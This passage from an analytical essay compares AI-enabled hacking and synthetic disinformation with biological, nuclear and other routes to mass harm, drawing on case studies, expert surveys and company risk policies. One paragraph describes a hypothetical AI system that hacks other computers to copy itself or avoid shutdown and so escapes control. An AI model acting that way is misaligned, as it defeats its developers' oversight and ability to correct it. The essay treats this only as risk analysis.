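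The share was 29 percent for organised militias, and most of that effect appeared in villages near those with reception, apparently because listeners recruited men from neighbouring villages. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a less extreme station, had no detectable effect, so the content of the broadcasts probably mattered more than access to a radio.

Perpetrators gave radio a smaller role. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a survey of 210 convicted men who had confessed. About 85 percent of those he asked said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person. Straus also found that the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from after mid-May, when most of the killing was over.

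These findings are strong evidence against the popular belief that radio drove the genocide, but they are compatible with an effect of about a tenth. A man whose recruiter had listened to RTLM could truthfully say that radio had not led him to kill. Straus himself concludes that the station had a marginal but real effect.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars and at work, and one militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio, then told people below what he had heard. Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that the model predicted participation just as well. Given two villages, it picked the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with reception and 64.5 percent without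 it.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because if people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would tend to understate the station's effect. The prediction test is harder to dismiss, although something that caused a tenth of the violence might make little difference to which of two villages had more participants. The station probably increased the killing, but the estimate of one-tenth is much less certain than reporting it to a decimal place suggests.

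RTLM had advantages that AI cannot supply. Its listeners knew that the government and militias stood behind it, whereas an anonymous account posting a synthetic video has no militia behind it and cannot promise anyone immunity from punishment. Many listeners also had no other source of news. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to primary school.

AI could help more with the message itself. RTLM often broadcast reports of rebel atrocities, and a propagandist can now produce footage of atrocities that never happened. The recruitment pattern in Rwanda also suggests that such footage might only have to convince a few hundred local organisers who already had weapons and followers, rather than millions of people.

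False footage has led to killings on a small scale. In 2018, villagers in the Indian state of Maharashtra lynched five men after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One video shared in India during that panic was an edited clip from a Pakistani child-safety campaign. Killing thousands of people requires organisation, and usually a government that takes part or does not intervene. Sudan has had both armed groups and synthetic recordings of their commanders, but no public evidence links a massacre there to a fake.

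### From a false alarm to nuclear war

In November 2008, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert. Voice cloning would make such a call easier to repeat. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that American and Pakistani leaders have since reacted to AI-generated images and shared them.

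Warning systems have also reported attacks that were not happening. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. In 1979, American screens had shown a massive Soviet strike because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system, but officers checked other sensors and found nothing. An intruder who wanted to start a war would have to make several separate systems show the same false attack at once.

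Forging a launch order is harder still. A video of a president announcing a strike might frighten the public, but missile crews act on coded orders that they check against their own codes. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that almost anyone in a conflict can now make deepfakes of an opponent's military leaders. These could more plausibly confuse ordinary troops, who may take instructions by radio or telephone.

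An intruder might do more damage by blocking communications than by forging orders. A leader who suddenly loses contact with warning satellites or missile bases may suspect that an attack has begun. Even spying could raise this suspicion, because a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear network may be unable to tell whether they came to read messages or to disable weapons. No government has publicly reported an attack of this kind on its nuclear command system, but a government might keep one secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

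The victim might also blame the wrong country. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korea and misled some analysts for a time. Nobody retaliated against North Korea. Investigators had months to find the truth, but they would not have that long during a nuclear crisis.

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers, and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. The security scholar Herbert Lin worries that AI-made disinformation would overload analysts in that time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises his three hypothetical crises, over Taiwan, North Korea and a NATO exercise. These illustrate how a war might start this way, but they can't be used to estimate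 how often the safeguards would fail.

Short deadlines for deciding whether to retaliate matter less to a country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike, because its leaders can wait, telephone the other side, and still retaliate. AI might also give them more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that better early warning could reduce the danger of accidental escalation.

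| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| A hoax makes a leader or minister of a nuclear state react | Yes, in 2008 and 2016 |
| A warning system reports an attack that is not happening | Yes, by accident, including in 1979 and 1983 |
| An attacker plants a false warning deliberately | No publicly known case |
| Other sensors, officers and contact with the other side all fail to expose it | No |
| A leader orders a nuclear strike because of it | No |

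The last two steps are unlikely in peacetime, but a crisis could weaken several safeguards together. Suppose four safeguards fail independently, each one time in 20. All four will then fail about once in 160,000 attempts. If fear and lack of time raise each failure rate to one in three, all four will fail about once in 81 attempts. These rates are invented to illustrate why a fake that could normally do little might be dangerous when armies are already on alert.

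AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not hand the nuclear launch decision to a machine. A US law calls for keeping a human involved, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in 2024. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* warns that AI systems that speed up the work before that decision could leave someone like Petrov no time for doubts. Both could be right, because a president can make the final choice and still rely on an inaccurate AI summary.

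Disinformation can also raise the risk of nuclear war when its audience doesn't believe it. In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated* notes that there was never any evidence for this. Western governments rejected the claim, but it made them fear that Russia was inventing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon itself. CSIS's *Six Days in October* describes the episode as possibly the most dangerous nuclear crisis the United States had faced in decades.

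According to *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), the political scientist Polina Sinovets argues that the campaign included deepfakes and aimed to protect Russian troops as they withdrew across the Dnipro river. The alarm came mainly from who was making the claim and what Russia's generals were saying in private, so a better deepfake would probably have added little to it.

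### From hacking to other weapons

According to 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, cyberattacks are unlikely to threaten human survival unless they give someone access to another weapon. That weapon could be a stolen AI model. A thief who copied the model's weights (its parameters) could use it as freely as an open-weight model.

In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. That model was too weak to help much with a weapon. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading company's best model, though a spy who stole one would have good reason to keep it secret.

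The size of a large model's file gives defenders some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than nine days, giving the company more time to discover it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data for this reason. The limit would offer less protection against an employee who could carry out a disk.

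Someone who stole an AI model would still need expensive computers to run it and a use for it that open-weight models couldn't already serve. For hacking, the stolen model's advantage over the best open-weight models might last only months. It could last longer if the thief took a much stronger model that the company had never released. Such a model could help with a biological weapon, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

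Hackers might steal biological research. In July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian spies of targeting organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. The spies apparently wanted to learn about vaccines, but hackers could use similar methods to steal unpublished work on dangerous pathogens, which might save a weapons programme some time. No group is publicly known to have stolen biological data and then built a weapon with it.

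Attackers have come closer to causing a disaster at a hazardous plant. In 2017, malware later named Triton reached the safety controllers that are meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant before an explosion or a toxic leak. The malware apparently malfunctioned and caused a safe shutdown, which led to its discovery. A toxic leak can kill thousands of people, as one did at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

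To cause a disaster like Bhopal, a hacker would need to target a plant that stores enough poison near enough people. They would also have to defeat protections such as mechanical relief valves, which open under pressure regardless of any computer command. AI might help them understand the plant's documents, but it could not physically remove the valves. A successful attack could easily exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would fall far short of a million deaths unless many plants failed together or the damage spread through other infrastructure.

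### Hacks and forgeries together

A hacker who steals genuine documents can make a forgery much easier to believe. In December 2020, hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency. When some of the documents appeared online, the agency said the culprits had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. The agency could not dismiss the leak as fake because much of it was real.

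A few forgeries are also hard to find when they are mixed in with many genuine documents. If five of 10,000 leaked emails are forged, a journalist who checks 100 at random has about a 5 percent chance of picking any of the forgeries. Journalists usually check the most sensational messages first, which improves their chances. AI can help the forger by learning the victim's style from the genuine messages, much as an Iranian operator used Claude to imitate an activist from his Telegram posts. But many email systems add digital signatures that expose later changes, and AI cannot produce a valid signature unless the forger has the key.

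The same combination can make a small attack look like a stolen election. During Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, hackers planted software that would have made the electoral commission's website show a far-right candidate, Dmytro Yarosh, as the winner with 37 percent of the vote. He had received less than 1 percent. Officials removed the software shortly before it was due to run, but Russian state television broadcast the false result anyway.

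In 2020, Iranian hackers took data on more than 100,000 American voters. They sent threatening emails to Democrats while posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and circulated a fake video of someone hacking voter records to cast fraudulent ballots. American officials blamed Iran within days.

Neither operation changed the count or led to mass violence. Paper ballots are a strong safeguard because officials can recount them whatever a website or video shows. But a recount only helps if the losing side accepts it. The crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 believed the election had been stolen, mainly because the defeated president and his allies told them so, and many recounts and court rulings had not changed their minds. A forgery would therefore be most dangerous if a leader with armed supporters endorsed it, though such a leader might be able to incite violence without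 one.

### Can anyone test the idea of slow damage?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. An accumulative catastrophe follows slow damage that leaves institutions too weak to survive a shock. Hacking and disinformation are much more likely to cause an accumulative catastrophe than a decisive one.

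Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes part of this idea more exact. He argues that AI may cause several harms, that they may interact, and that the result may be an existential catastrophe. The interaction claim is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. For two harms, A and B, this means

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

where H is the amount of harm. For example, cyberattacks might use up the money and staff that a government needs in a pandemic, while disinformation makes people ignore its advice. Bales points to COVID-19, which at times left Britain's health system with little spare capacity for anything else. He also suggests that rich people who can protect themselves from the damage may have less reason to repair it.

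Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack. He also acknowledges that one harm can reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. His argument therefore can't be used to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Its final steps, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny, are conjecture.

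The claim that "it makes everything worse" is as hard to refute as the claim that fakes gradually teach people to doubt everything. A believer can blame a disaster on earlier damage to trust, and if none happens, can say the damage may still be accumulating. But researchers can test Bales's inequality on a small scale.

Researchers could run a flood exercise with emergency teams, randomly assigning each team to face failed computers, fake evacuation orders, both or neither. Suppose the computer failure alone delays evacuation by four hours and the fake orders alone delay it by three. If the two harms merely add up, teams that face both will be seven hours late. A delay of 15 hours would support the claim that the harms make each other worse, while a delay of seven or less would count against it, at least for these two harms.

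Real disasters could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could compare how quickly towns recover from floods when their local government was hit by a cyberattack in the previous year with how quickly similar towns recover when it was not. Finding enough cases would be difficult. If 300 towns suffer a serious flood each year and 2 percent of them have had a recent attack, there would be only six such towns a year. Researchers would also have to account for the possibility that badly run towns are worse at both cybersecurity and flood control.

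The accumulative view also predicts that a society worn down by attacks should take longer to recover from later ones of similar severity, which existing records could test. Recovery should get faster if people learn from the attacks. Ukraine's power companies are an encouraging example. Hackers caused blackouts there in 2015 and 2016, but in April 2022 Ukrainian defenders, with foreign help, stopped another attempt before it cut off power. Trust may not recover in the same way, because it is easier to replace a faulty controller than to persuade people to believe a government's next warning.

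## How do the two threats compare with more direct routes to mass harm?

AI-enabled cyberattacks and synthetic disinformation are much more common than biological or nuclear attacks, but much less able to kill millions of people by themselves. People who rank threats by how often they do harm therefore tend to put hacking and disinformation near the top, while those who rank them by the worst possible outcome usually put pathogens and nuclear weapons first.

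### Six threats side by side

The death tolls in this table are rough judgements based on past events and published scenarios. They are not forecasts.

| | Cyberattacks | Synthetic disinformation | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of use | Hundreds of reported attacks involving AI | Common in elections and wars | A few attacks without AI; no publicly known major attack with it | Used in wars and by terrorists; no publicly known major attack with AI | Two bombs in 1945 | Drones that can follow a target by themselves, in recent wars |
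| Capable actors | Many states and criminal groups, and more and more novices | Almost anyone can make a fake; far fewer can reach a mass audience | Some states; an unknown number of skilled groups | Most states with a chemical industry; a few armed groups | Nine states | Dozens of states; some armed groups with simple versions |
| Main remaining obstacles | Staying undetected; causing lasting physical damage | Winning an audience; getting people to act | Laboratory skill, materials and testing | Making and spreading large amounts | Getting enriched uranium or plutonium | Manufacturing; jamming and other defences |
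| Largest plausible death toll | Thousands; millions only if essential services fail for weeks | Few directly; otherwise as many as die in the violence it triggers | Tens of millions or more | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds of millions; billions if famine follows | Thousands; more in a large war |
| Speed | Minutes to days, after preparation | Hours for a panic; years for lost trust | Weeks to months | Minutes to days | Under an hour, then years of famine | Hours to months |
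| Recoverability | Usually days to months; years if large equipment is lost | Quick for one fake; slow for trust | The outbreak can end, but nobody can recall the pathogen | Mostly local contamination | Decades, perhaps never | As after other wars |
| Further events needed for mass death | A long failure of services, or another weapon | People who decide to use violence | None once it spreads widely | None | None after launch | Usually a war |

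A cyberattack that blacked out a continent for weeks could kill more people than any single chemical attack has, though nobody has shown that such a cyberattack is possible. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to about 5,000 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing ten times as many takes roughly ten times as much of it.

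Pathogens are different because they multiply. If each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round, about 100 days later. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but COVID-19 still caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to the World Health Organization. Malware can copy itself even faster, but an infected computer kills someone only if that person depended on it and had no substitute.

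The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the uranium or plutonium, and AI helps least with that. The nine states that already have nuclear weapons could kill enormous numbers of people without AI. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked sunlight, although other researchers dispute how much smoke there would be. AI is more likely to affect nuclear risk by influencing warnings of attack and decisions to launch than by helping anyone build a bomb.

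With autonomous weapons, AI is part of the weapon itself. It can let a few people direct many drones, which removes one old limit on violence, the need to persuade many soldiers to fight. But somebody still has to build each drone, and each one can kill only a few people.

### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

AI models can provide a great deal of information about biology, but there is little evidence on how much they help an inexperienced person in a laboratory. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory problems. The test is useful because it covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own fields.

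Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt harmless tasks resembling parts of virus research, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, or four or five people in each. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the difference.

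The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Too few participants succeeded for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit, and today's models are much more capable. The trial tested only novices, but 80,000 Hours also worries about sophisticated groups using specialised AI design tools.

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon, and OpenAI took a similar step two months later. These precautions reflect the companies' uncertainty and don't show how much help the models gave.

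AI has so far been more useful to hackers than to anyone trying to make a biological weapon, partly because a hacking agent can test an idea in seconds and try again. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and then have to work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI developers and government institutes consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack credible. It treats the first such attack as still to come and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how it might happen.

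### Could cyberattacks threaten human survival by themselves?

80,000 Hours argues that even the most damaging cyberattacks would not come close to causing extinction. It worries most about biological weapons, because pathogens can spread widely before anyone detects them. It expects any existential risk from hacking to come mostly through another danger, such as a pathogen or a nuclear launch.

This seems right about extinction, since some people depend very little on computers and others could repair them or learn to live without them. No reply to 80,000 Hours describes a believable way for malware alone to kill everyone.

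One good reply is that extinction is too strict a test for most purposes. It suits an organisation that wants to guide people into careers that protect humanity's long-term future, but a health minister has to care about an attack that might kill 10,000 people even if it could not cause extinction.

Another reply is that a risk is no smaller for being indirect. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a pandemic weapon from public information, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it can also steal unpublished research. Laboratory computer security that prevented the theft would then remove two-thirds of the risk, even though the virus would cause all the deaths. Analysts should count those deaths only once, however, because including them in the totals for both hacking and biological weapons would overstate the combined risk.

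Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, puts cyberattacks closer to biological weapons than 80,000 Hours does. He calls both uniquely dangerous in the near term because they rely heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming available to more people. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, a computer virus aimed at an enemy's financial system spreads through AI systems across the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Martin places misinformation in a category he calls "decay", which he rates as highly plausible but moderate to low in severity. He ranks war as the greatest threat. He says his scores reflect first impressions rather than rigorous analysis, so they are one researcher's view and do little to settle the question.

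Another reply is that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes might need to break into other computers to copy itself or avoid being shut down. Hacking would then matter even without human attackers, because it could let the system escape human control. This doesn't refute 80,000 Hours, since the eventual harm would come from whatever the system did next, but it helps explain why AI developers watch their systems' hacking skills so closely.

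Disinformation depends even more on other events, and its contribution is harder to trace. Investigators can rarely establish that a soldier would have held fire if he had not seen a video, whereas they can often confirm that a thief copied a file.

### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed expert comparison of AI risks. It reports a Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts in 37 countries. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the large advances in AI hacking of 2026.

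For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at an average of 21.0 percent for "weapons and cyberattacks" and 12.8 percent for "false information". With "pragmatic" measures, their average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12 percent.

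Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed this up as one-in-five odds that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The study did not find that experts see a one-in-five chance of millions of deaths, though readers could easily conclude this from the summary.

The 21.0 percent figure is for a single category that covers malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts may have been thinking mostly of expensive cyberattacks or mostly of an engineered pandemic, and nobody can work out a separate figure for hacking from the average.

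Harm could also count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level reached by any one kind. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, with "multiple countries without power" as an example. An expert who took that example literally might have counted the accidental blackout of April 2025, which cut off power to most of Spain and Portugal for hours but killed few people.

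The question did not require the harm to come from a single event, either. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", so they could reasonably have added up many smaller losses. Ordinary cybercrime costing a little over $20 billion a year would then pass the threshold by 2030. At least one expert did reason from yearly totals when commenting on discrimination by AI systems. An estimate of 21 percent might seem low to someone adding up losses this way and alarmingly high to someone picturing a million deaths.

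The 12.8 percent is even easier to misread, because "false information" in this study means falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. The category would include a chatbot that gives thousands of people the same wrong medical advice, but not a deepfake made to start a riot. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists deliberate campaigns under a separate risk, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", and the loss of a shared sense of reality under a third.

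Saeri and colleagues do not state a figure in their written results for deliberate disinformation without new measures. With pragmatic measures, the figure must lie between 5 and 10 percent, because all 24 risks remained above 5 percent and disinformation was not among the five above 10. That range is not specific to synthetic media, since the category also includes surveillance and censorship. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 22.1 percent included disinformation and 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks.

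ADAPT Centre's *Experts Warn of “Disinformation Explosion” Fueled by AI, ATHENA Project Finds* (2025) describes a smaller study that focused on deliberate campaigns from abroad. A panel of 27 European experts predicted that foreign information manipulation would grow exponentially within three to five years, and warned that it could incite violence and manipulate financial markets. But more propaganda would not necessarily attract more readers or have more influence.

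The Delphi averages also rest on fewer opinions than the total of 272 suggests. Only 84 of the experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 71 in false information. People may choose a field because its dangers already worry them. The 95 percent intervals overlap (15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 8.9 to 18.1 percent for false information), so the study is only moderate evidence that experts consider weapons and cyberattacks more likely to cause a catastrophe.

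An average can also hide deep disagreement. If 80 experts put the chance at 5 percent and another 20 put it at 85 percent, the average is 21 percent, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and they describe the results as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

### Why forecasting tournaments give lower numbers

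According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The 21.0 percent figure is 60 times the highest of these estimates and 2,100 times the lowest.

Much of this gap comes from the different thresholds. The tournament estimates concern roughly 800 million deaths, while the Delphi threshold was a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. An expert could consistently believe that AI-enabled attacks have a 20 percent chance of costing more than $100 billion and a 0.01 percent chance of killing 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues think their results agree with other forecasts to within a factor of ten, but a range that wide could include both 3 percent and 21 percent, which would call for different policies.

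The two kinds of study also rely on different people. Specialists know more about their field, but they often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. That record is a good reason to take superforecasters seriously, but it is less reassuring here because it mostly covers events within a year or two, and nobody has had the chance to build a record of predicting global catastrophes.

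### Surveys that measure concern

Disinformation ranks highest when researchers ask people how concerned they are. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about half of them to rate 11 scenarios. 80,000 Hours reports the shares who felt "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
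| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |

These answers do not mean that researchers thought deepfakes would do more harm than engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that someone might be concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. By 2023 almost every researcher would have seen a deepfake, but none would have lived through an AI-assisted pandemic attack. The totals also ignore how strongly concerned each researcher was, so one who was substantially concerned about deepfakes adds as much to the deepfake total as one who was extremely concerned about viruses adds to the virus total.

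More recent surveys have asked other questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is good evidence of general unease, but researchers could give the same answer out of fear of hacking, pathogens, unemployment or loss of control.

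International bodies that consider present harm tend to rank the two threats highly. *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026* (Singh and Jagolinzer, 2026) notes that the World Economic Forum's latest risk report places misinformation and disinformation among the top short-term global risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) names criminal misuse, the integrity of information and the safety of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It says these have already done real harm, while the possible triggers of a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It recommends a fast response to frequent harms, and tests before release for harms that would be hard to reverse. Its ranking leaves out military uses of AI, so it doesn't show how disinformation compares with autonomous weapons in war.

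### How companies and regulators choose what to test

AI developers generally agree that hacking belongs on the list of severe risks, but they disagree about persuasion. In 2026 OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level. In the 2025 version of its safety rules, that level applied to abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rating is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to use the model to cause such harm.

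OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under these rules when it revised them in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. Under the revised rules, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda that slowly weakens public trust fits these criteria poorly, even if it eventually does great harm.

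The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the main list to a group for further research, although a nuclear weapon is far deadlier than most malware. A company's list therefore depends on what a new model might change and what the company can test, as well as on how many people could die, which is why it isn't a ranking of the world's dangers.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. A chatbot that moved opinions by ten points in an experiment would not meet this threshold without some reason to expect severe harm as a result.

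The European Union's code of practice lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. The code includes it partly because the EU's rules protect fundamental rights and democratic processes as well as lives. California's law, which uses thresholds of casualties and property damage, leaves disinformation out.

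### How the yardstick can reverse the ranking

Two careful people could agree on every fact and still rank the threats differently. As an invented example, suppose that 20 serious cyberattacks will occur over ten years, each costing $5 billion and killing ten people. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance over the same period of an engineered pandemic that would cost $5 trillion and kill ten million people.

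| Yardstick over ten years | Cyberattacks | Engineered pandemic | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any harm | Certain | 1% | Cyberattacks |
| Expected financial loss | $100 billion | $50 billion | Cyberattacks |
| Expected deaths | 200 | 100,000 | Pandemic |
| Chance of a million deaths | 0% | 1% | Pandemic |

The cyberattacks cause larger financial losses, but the pandemic kills more people, so comparing their total harm requires putting a price on a death. In this example, the pandemic is worse at any price above about $500,000. American government agencies commonly use about $13 million. At that price, the cyberattacks cost about $103 billion and the pandemic about $1.35 trillion.

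The result also depends on the probability of the pandemic, the number experts know least about. If it were 0.1 percent, the pandemic's expected cost would fall to $135 billion, only slightly more than that of the cyberattacks. At 0.01 percent, it would fall to $13.5 billion, far less than that of the cyberattacks.

Disinformation is harder to fit into such a table because much of its harm is political. Saeri and colleagues rank permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but they acknowledge that it might be closer to 100 million. If disinformation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a regime, the risk would be equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths on the first valuation and 100,000 on the second. The higher figure equals the expected deaths from the hypothetical pandemic at its original 1 percent probability.
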